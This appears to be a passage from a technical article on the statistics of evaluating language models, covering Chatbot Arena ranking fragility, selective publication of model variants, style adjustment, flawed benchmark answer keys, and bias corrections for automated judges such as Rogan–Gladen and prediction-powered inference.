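Cycles seem to be a minor problem in real votes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models and measured how much of the variation in results was cyclic, meaning that no set of single scores could reproduce it. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% produced by chance in 2,000 simulated sets of votes without any real cycles. The excess is statistically significant but small. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes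 hardly any better. However, it also found that the same rating gap corresponds to different win rates depending on how similar the two models' answers are, which a single score cannot capture, so the conversion in the table above is less dependable for closely related models.

The formula also treats all voters as interchangeable. Suppose casual users cast 80% of the votes and choose A over B 55% of the time, while programmers cast the other 20% and choose A only 40% of the time. A wins 52% of the votes overall and ranks higher, although programmers would be better off with B. Such a split may not be visible in the votes. If A and B each win half the votes, everyone may be indifferent, or half the voters may strongly prefer each model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify the different types of voter, and that people would have to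 rank three or more responses to make this possible.

Voters and their prompts also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, in most cases without listing them as retired. A retired model's score comes from old prompts and opponents. Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to frequently repeated match-ups, but no weighting can show how a retired model would handle new prompts.

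### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how many votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (about 0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

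Testing every pair of votes would have meant fitting the model about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead used calculus to estimate how much the gap between two models would change if each vote counted slightly less. If the other models' scores stay fixed, removing one of model $i$'s votes changes its score by roughly

$$\Delta\theta_i \approx \frac{p - y}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the model wins that vote, $y$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, and the sum covers all its votes. Upsets have the most influence. Removing a loss that the model had a 95% chance of winning raises its score almost twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent. The method removes the votes with the most influence in the chosen direction and then refits the model exactly. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, though it may miss others.

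The formula also shows why two votes were enough. For a model with 5,000 votes and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, removing two such upsets adds about a third of a point to its rating. Arena describes models within five points as statistically indistinguishable, so the two versions of GPT-4 were almost certainly tied for practical purposes.

Other rankings were harder to change. In MT-Bench, changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions made the ranking more robust. A wider gap between the top models could also explain this, because MT-Bench compared only six models and the share of votes needed grows with the gap.

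A bootstrap interval measures a different kind of stability. Bootstrapping resamples the votes at random, so upsets that help a model mostly cancel out those that hurt it. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials. Their method instead selects votes whose removal shifts the ranking in the same direction.

The two kinds of stability can differ even in a very large sample. Suppose A beats B by 510,000 votes to 490,000. The standard error of A's 51% share is 0.05 percentage points, so the lead is far too large to be explained by sampling error. But removing 20,000 of A's wins, or 2% of all votes, would erase it. With ten times as many votes and the same split, the confidence interval would be narrower, but removing 2% of the votes would still erase the lead. Ranking models by whether their intervals overlap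 doesn't solve the problem. Under that rule, removing 29 of the Chatbot Arena votes changed which models shared first place.

The result shows how much a few careless or dishonest voters could affect the ranking. It doesn't show that the published order was wrong, because votes wouldn't be deleted in this way by accident. The bootstrap doesn't account for this risk because it assumes that the votes are independent draws from the population of interest. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

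### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also exploit random error without touching a single vote. Suppose it privately tests $K$ equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

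| Variants tested | Expected maximum | Gain if noise is 22.5 points | Gain if noise is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 13 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 45 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 51 points | 11 points |

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena in the three months before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten in the same period. The site let developers withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

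Outsiders cannot see the scores of Meta's variants, so they do not know how much Meta gained from testing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. Arena is right, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the better score.

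The more important dispute was over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten, although elsewhere in the paper they reported about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and calculated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

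Messing estimates that publishing the best of 27 variants would gain 45 points in the Chatbot Arena sample described earlier, which had a median of 163 matches per model. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so at 3,464 votes, the median for a newly listed model, the projected gain is 45 × √(163/3,464), or about 10 points. This is close to Arena's figure, and both imply noise of about five points.

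A 10-point gain raises a model's win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to only 51.4%, which users would hardly notice. But on a crowded leaderboard, the same gain can change the model's rank. In the *Arena-Rank* example, it would have lifted the eighth-placed model to fourth.

These calculations assume equally good variants. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects a true difference. On average, that share equals the reliability of the scores. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, reliability is 100/125 = 0.8. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 18 of those points would be real. Arena similarly argues that private testing helps developers find their best model. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be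 the best for other uses. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena responded that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen in live voting.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants and see the results before choosing one. It doesn't adopt Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every score and set a fixed limit on variants. However, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The selection effect doesn't bias new votes, so pooling them with an equal number of earlier ones reduces a 10-point inflation to about 5, and the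 inflation keeps shrinking as new votes accumulate.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

More votes do not remove voters' preference for long or neatly formatted answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard added style to the regression:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z \qquad z \propto \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

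Here $\ell$ is the length of a response and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and lists had the next largest, 0.031. If two responses were otherwise equal, a difference of one unit in rescaled length would therefore give the longer one about 56% of the votes. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

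Because every model has its own score, the estimate of $\gamma$ comes mainly from how results between the same models vary with the length of their answers. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The adjusted score then estimates how A would do against answers of the same length and format.

A longer answer may win because it is better. LMSYS gives the example of a response to a reasoning question that sets out its working, which can make it both longer and more accurate. If a model's answers are always one unit longer than its rivals', the adjustment lowers its rating by about 43 points relative to theirs. If half of the length effect comes from useful detail, it wrongly removes about 22 of those points. The adjustment can also remove too little. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, the estimate of voters' preference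 for length will be too low, and the adjustment will leave some of the bias in place.

Matched pairs would separate the two effects, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. The same adjustment may not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, so it made the unadjusted ranking the default there.

Correcting for position is safer, because the side of the screen on which a response appears is unrelated to its quality. Arena added this correction in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats, where users favoured the response on the left. Instead of adjusting votes for factual accuracy, Arena measures it more directly. Since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models by how accurate their responses are.

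## Wrong or disputed reference labels

To rank models by accuracy, an evaluator needs reference labels, the answers that count as correct. People write most of these labels and sometimes get them wrong. When a label is wrong, the evaluator marks a correct response as incorrect.

### The ceiling set by an answer key

Let $e$ be the share of questions for which the key is wrong, $a$ the model's true accuracy, and $m$ the chance that the model gives the key's wrong answer to one of those questions. If the key's errors are unrelated to difficulty, the expected score is

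$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

With 5% of the key wrong, and ignoring lucky matches with its errors ($m = 0$), the results are as follows.

| True accuracy | Score | Apparent error rate | Share of apparent errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92.15% | 7.85% | 64% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 5.95% | 84% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 100% |

The 99% model makes a third as many mistakes as the 97% model, but its apparent error rate is only a quarter lower.

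If 5% of a test's keyed answers are wrong, a model that scores above 95% must be reproducing some of those errors. To score 97%, it has to give the wrong keyed answer to at least two fifths of the affected questions. It may share a misconception with the question writer, or its developers may have trained it on the answers. Errors in the key can also reverse a ranking. For example, a model that correctly answers 97% of the correctly keyed questions and reproduces half of the key's errors scores 94.65%, while a model that correctly answers 99% of those questions and reproduces none of the errors scores 94.05%.

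### How auditors find errors

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues searched widely used machine-learning test sets for wrong labels and showed that these errors can lead people to choose the worse model. Later, 14 experts re-annotated part of MMLU to produce MMLU-Redux. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) compared its corrections with MMLU-Redux on 100 shared questions. The two sets of corrections differed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

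Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up fifteen older tests and called the new versions platinum benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. This method saves a great deal of reading, but it misses any flawed question on which all the models match the key, so their counts of flawed questions are minimums.

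In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, 26 were removed as flawed and one was relabelled. Models averaged 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 after it. The 27 flawed questions had accounted for only about five of the average model's errors, so models usually matched the answer key even on flawed questions. They may have guessed what the writer meant or seen the answers in training. The share of flawed questions can therefore be much larger than their effect on scores.

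The cleaning also exposed real model errors that people had been dismissing as label noise. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, and answered that a school trip needed 738 buses when it needed 737.

Audits of harder tests have found more flaws. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Models solved each question eight times to help find suspicious answers. The experts approved 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the explanation or notation rather than the answer. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter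 of the test.

Building a test from questions that a model fails raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions and on 10% of the rest. A test made from its failures will then have wrong labels on 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34%, of its questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used human checks to estimate a similar share, 36%, in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs. For each of the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of errors were on images that the paper's audit flagged as mislabelled.

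### Whether corrections change rankings

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited benchmarks for turning everyday-language questions into database queries. An AI agent checked each reference query against the database, and SQL experts reviewed the agent's reports. They found flaws, including ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers. For example, one question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten.

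They then corrected 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 systems on both versions. Systems moved by up to nine places, and CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The systems' rankings on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with their rankings on the full set, but only 0.32 with their rankings on the corrected sample. The 0.32 figure is imprecise because it is based on 16 systems (the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7), but the choice of questions doesn't explain the change, since both rankings used versions of the same 100 questions.

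Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review apparent model failures on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases, the physicists attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading software and only 19 to the model. The software for one benchmark, PHYBench, gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number.

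| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 39.5 → 87.6 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| UGPhysics | 78.3 → 87.8 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 53.5 → 85.2 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 28.6 → 78.2 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first on PHYBench and overtook Gemini on UGPhysics. But for these two benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and dropped the flawed ones, which favours that model. Its final leads over Gemini are also too small to be meaningful with fewer than 90 questions. The sounder finding for PHYBench is that Gemini's original 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol disappeared. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where questions were not chosen based on any model's failures, the three models kept their order.

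The scores before and after aren't strictly comparable, because some questions were changed or dropped and several tests were graded differently. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the original questions after the physicists derived their own reference answers and regraded it, so most of its gain came from the grading and reference answers rather than from easier wording.

AI auditors make such reviews cheaper. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an auditor read models' recorded attempts and flagged tasks as flawed. Removing those tasks raised scores by an average of 10.5% and changed leaderboard positions. However, an auditor may be more likely to flag a task after seeing a failed attempt, and removing failed tasks raises scores even if the tasks are sound. The study includes a test meant to rule out this bias.

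### Scores above the ceiling

Unit tests, which serve as the reference labels for code, can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the benchmark), such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. If all 82 were impossible and the rest of the benchmark were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

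GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning contained details about the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model's training data included information about the solutions, stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

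OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, yet the best models passed 80.3%. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. The models may have seen the solutions before, but some tests also let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A score above the estimated share of sound tasks is therefore a reason to look for leaked answers, but not proof of them.

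### When models look better than experts

Expert ratings can be so inconsistent that a model agrees with an expert better than another expert does. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of mathematics lessons in about 300 American classrooms. Sixty-three trained raters scored videos of the lessons on 13 qualities of teaching. Hardy trained small language models called encoders on transcripts and the experts' ratings, and compared them with earlier GPT models that had received only instructions.

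Two experts' ratings of the quality of teachers' explanations correlated at 0.27, while an encoder's ratings correlated with an expert's at 0.46. On all 13 qualities, the encoders correlated better with an expert than a second expert did. According to test theory, if two experts' ratings correlate at $r$ because each contains independent error, a measure with no random error would correlate with one expert's ratings at $\sqrt{r}$, here 0.52. A model that predicts the average expert's rating can therefore beat any single expert by being less noisy, even if it also learns the experts' shared biases.

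Hardy then looked at how much of the variance in ratings came from stable differences between teachers.

| Quality rated | Experts | Encoders | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Precision of mathematical language | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Correcting students' errors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The encoders' ratings of explanations didn't distinguish one teacher from another at all. The encoders had apparently learned to detect speech patterns that go with high ratings, rather than how well a teacher explains things.

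As a further check, Hardy compared experts' ratings of one lesson with models' ratings of a different lesson by the same teacher, then used Spearman's correction for measurement error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{expert, model}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{expert}}\;\rho_{\text{model}}}}$$

After this correction, the encoders mostly agreed with the experts, except on explanations, but the GPT models did not. When reliability is this low, a small change in the observed correlation greatly changes the corrected one. With the table's values for correcting students' errors, an observed correlation of 0.10 between experts and encoders is corrected to 0.88, and one of 0.05 to 0.44.

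Hardy also projected that an administrator who watched parts of two lessons with help from several encoders would produce ratings as dependable as those from two administrators who each watched five, an 80% saving. Adding the GPT models would make human ratings worse. Nobody has tried the combined system in schools, and Hardy advises against using the encoders in practice yet.

### Questions with several defensible answers

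Sometimes a reference label is disputed because the question has more than one reasonable answer. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because a single rater may find both readings reasonable.

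Most rating forms require a single answer, which hides cases where a rater considers more than one answer reasonable. A form can instead ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Two comments with the same forced-choice result can have very different response sets.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both reasonable | Forced choice: toxic | "Toxic" in the response set |
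|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| Comment 2 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

The forced-choice figure for the first comment assumes that raters who see both readings pick each one half the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the form tells raters what to do when several answers fit. Adding a "maybe" option, defined as "both answers are reasonable", would meet this condition.

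The problem gets worse when evaluators use forced choices to pick a judge. For example, people who see both a toxic and a non-toxic reading of a comment may usually answer "not toxic". Judge A identifies both readings but answers "toxic", while judge B identifies only the non-toxic reading. Judge B will agree with people more often, although judge A interprets the comments as they do. A company that wants to remove anything toxic on a reasonable reading would be better off with judge A.

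In an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The models differed widely in how they handled items with more than one acceptable rating. When judging the fluency of summaries, the probability that a model would also accept "fluent" after answering "not fluent" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. Measured by response sets, which include every rating a judge would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The final version adds a ninth model and puts the largest loss of consistency at 31%.

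These results depend on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers assumed different rates at which people would also have accepted the other answer, so the experiments show how badly forced choices could mislead, but not how often they do.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing, for each possible answer, the share of people who include it in their response set with the share of a judge's repeated responses that include it. Collecting both forced choices and response sets on just 100 items was enough to convert the remaining forced choices and select judges almost as well. Response sets require more thought from raters, and the judge's user, who knows its purpose, still has to decide what to do with a comment that is toxic on only one reading.

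### Estimating errors without a trusted label

If each question has only one right answer, two judges that disagree on 20% of questions can't both be right on those, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%. This minimum requires no other assumptions. The true total may be much higher, because the judges don't disagree when they make the same mistake.

Three judges allow an actual estimate, at the price of stronger assumptions. Take yes-or-no questions, and let judge $j$ be right with probability $p_j$ whichever answer is correct. If the judges make mistakes independently, the rate $A_{jk}$ at which two of them agree satisfies

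$$2A_{jk} - 1 = (2p_j - 1)(2p_k - 1)$$

Three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so one must also assume that the judges do better than chance. The Dawid–Skene model extends this logic to judges whose error rates depend on the correct answer.

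The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is the most likely to fail. If judges 1 and 2 share some mistakes, they might agree on 84% of questions with no change in anyone's accuracy. The formula would then give accuracies of 98%, 86% and 67%, which would be wrong but would fit the three agreement rates perfectly. Adding a fourth judge makes it possible to detect some failures of the assumption, because four accuracies must then fit six agreement rates.

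Another approach, confident learning, uses a model trained on the suspect labels and flags items to which the model confidently assigns a different label. It assumes that errors are exceptions to a mostly correct pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested this on scanned documents sorted by type. Confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, while a review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. The method caught at most 23% of the wrong labels, because many errors followed a consistent convention that the model had learned.

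Hardy also estimated each rater's severity, using a model that infers each lesson's score from all its ratings. The GPT models rated Black teachers more harshly than White teachers whose lessons had the same inferred score. Like other severity estimates, this one can't reveal a bias that all the raters share.

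## Correcting an automated judge with human labels

Trusted human labels can reveal a bias that every judge shares. People first label some of the responses that a judge has scored, and these labelled responses form a calibration set. The evaluator uses this set to work out how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, then corrects the judge's scores on the unlabelled responses. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected scores.

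### How a judge's errors distort a score

A judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it accepts a correct response. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. For a model with true accuracy $a$, the judge will on average accept a share

$$p = q_1 a + (1-q_0)(1-a) = Ja + (1-q_0) \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

$J$ is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, $J$ is 0.6 and the scores are as follows.

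| True accuracy | Raw score from the judge | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

The judge's errors raise the scores of weak models, which produce many wrong answers it can mistakenly accept, and lower the scores of strong models, which produce many correct answers it can mistakenly reject. All differences between models are multiplied by $J$, so the ten-point difference between the first two models becomes six. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scoring more responses doesn't remove this bias.

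A judge that usually agrees with people can still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share $r$ of responses and its mistakes all go the same way, the score it gives a model can be too high or too low by as much as $1-r$. The judge may overrate one model and underrate another, so 85% agreement guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

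### The Rogan–Gladen correction

To recover the true accuracy, the evaluator solves the equation above for $a$:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A raw score of 66% becomes (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The evaluator has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the calibration set, which adds random error. With $n$ responses scored only by the judge, and $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect responses in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

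$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{a}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + a^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses and people label another 200, finding 120 correct. The corrected score of 60% has a standard error of 5.0 points. The raw score of 66% has a standard error of only 1.5 points, but its 95% interval, from 63% to 69%, excludes the true accuracy. A poor judge makes the corrected score much less precise because the variance formula divides by $J^2$, so halving $J$ would quadruple the variance even if nothing else changed.

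In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a confidence interval from this variance. To make it reliable in small samples, they first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each error rate, and about two of each to the data behind the raw score. They simulated the judge in the example with 1,000 responses and 200 labels. Their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. At most levels, ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it.

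Lee and colleagues also estimate that, for this judge and a raw score of 30%, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. This case is unusually easy because the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, so a model that gets nothing right would score 30%. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off. Even in this case, their published formula gives a width of about 13 points if the 200 labels are split evenly between correct and incorrect responses. For a model that is right half the time, the width with the same labels is about 18 points, and narrowing it to 10 would take about 640 labels.

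### Whether the judge improves on the human labels

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of the labelled responses that are correct. In the example, this estimate has a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points. Using the corrected judge makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of 5.0 points, which would fall only to 4.4 with unlimited judge verdicts.

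Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, and both labels and judge verdicts are plentiful, the condition is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2} < a(1-a)$$

The right side is at most 1/4, so $q$ must exceed about 85%. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response helps only if the model's accuracy is between 17% and 83%. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the range widens to between 6% and 94%, but the judge still doesn't help with a model that gets nearly everything right.

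Lee and colleagues then checked seven judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google against Chatbot Arena votes on an older model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to beat the human votes, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Inconsistent voting is probably part of the reason, because no judge can reliably predict a vote that could have gone either way. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

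The extra variance can also make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues repeatedly split the Arena votes at random, used 10% for calibration and ranked six models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never matched the ranking from the human votes, and the corrected scores matched it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores matched it in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the correction added more random error than the bias it removed. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected scores did better than the raw scores, at 75% compared with 61%.

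### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's average bias directly:

$$\hat{a}_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat{p} - (\hat{p}_{\mathrm{cal}} - \bar{y})$$

Here $\hat{p}_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the share of the calibration set that the judge accepted, and $\bar{y}$ is the share that people accepted. If the judge accepts 132 of the 200 labelled responses and people accept 120, the judge's estimated bias is six percentage points. Subtracting this from 66% gives 60%.

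A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

$$\hat{a}_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar{y} + \lambda(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

If the judge accepts a larger share of responses outside the calibration set than inside it, the calibration set probably contains fewer correct responses than usual, so the estimate moves up. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. With plentiful judge verdicts, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance between verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. This value approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate.

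Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that no other standard estimator beats PPI++ for right-or-wrong verdicts. For a model with 50% accuracy, 200 randomly chosen human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

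| Sensitivity and specificity | $J$ | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.7 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 8.1 points | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 17.3 points | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |

Rogan–Gladen is less precise than PPI because it uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the share of labelled responses that are correct, which is also an estimate of the model's accuracy. PPI uses this share, but the share is a valid estimate only if the calibration set is a random sample of the responses under evaluation.

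Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen when the share of correct answers may have changed. Suppose the labels come from an earlier model that was right 75% of the time. The example judge's two kinds of error cancel at that accuracy, so PPI estimates zero bias. If a new model has a true accuracy of 50%, the judge gives it 60% and PPI leaves that score unchanged. PPI++ gives 66%, because it moves the score partway toward the earlier model's accuracy. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. These may differ, for instance if the new model makes subtler mistakes.

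Both methods extend to rating scales. PPI can use the scores as they are, while Rogan–Gladen needs the probability that the judge assigns each grade to items of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-grade scale for conference papers. It gave a "weak accept" to 312 papers when only 250 deserved one, and the correction brought the estimate to about 265. Six grades require estimating 36 probabilities, so rare grades need many more labels.

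### How many labels a judge can save

The most that PPI++ can gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues show that $m$ labels combined with a judge are worth at most

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without one, however many verdicts the judge provides. They prove that no unbiased method can do better with randomly sampled right-or-wrong verdicts. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.39, so 200 labels are worth about 325.

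Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades about 90 of the 100 answers correctly. Even if the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, it must also reject ten correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this favourable case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the human labels are worth 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. If the judge made half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on this multiple would rise from two to four.

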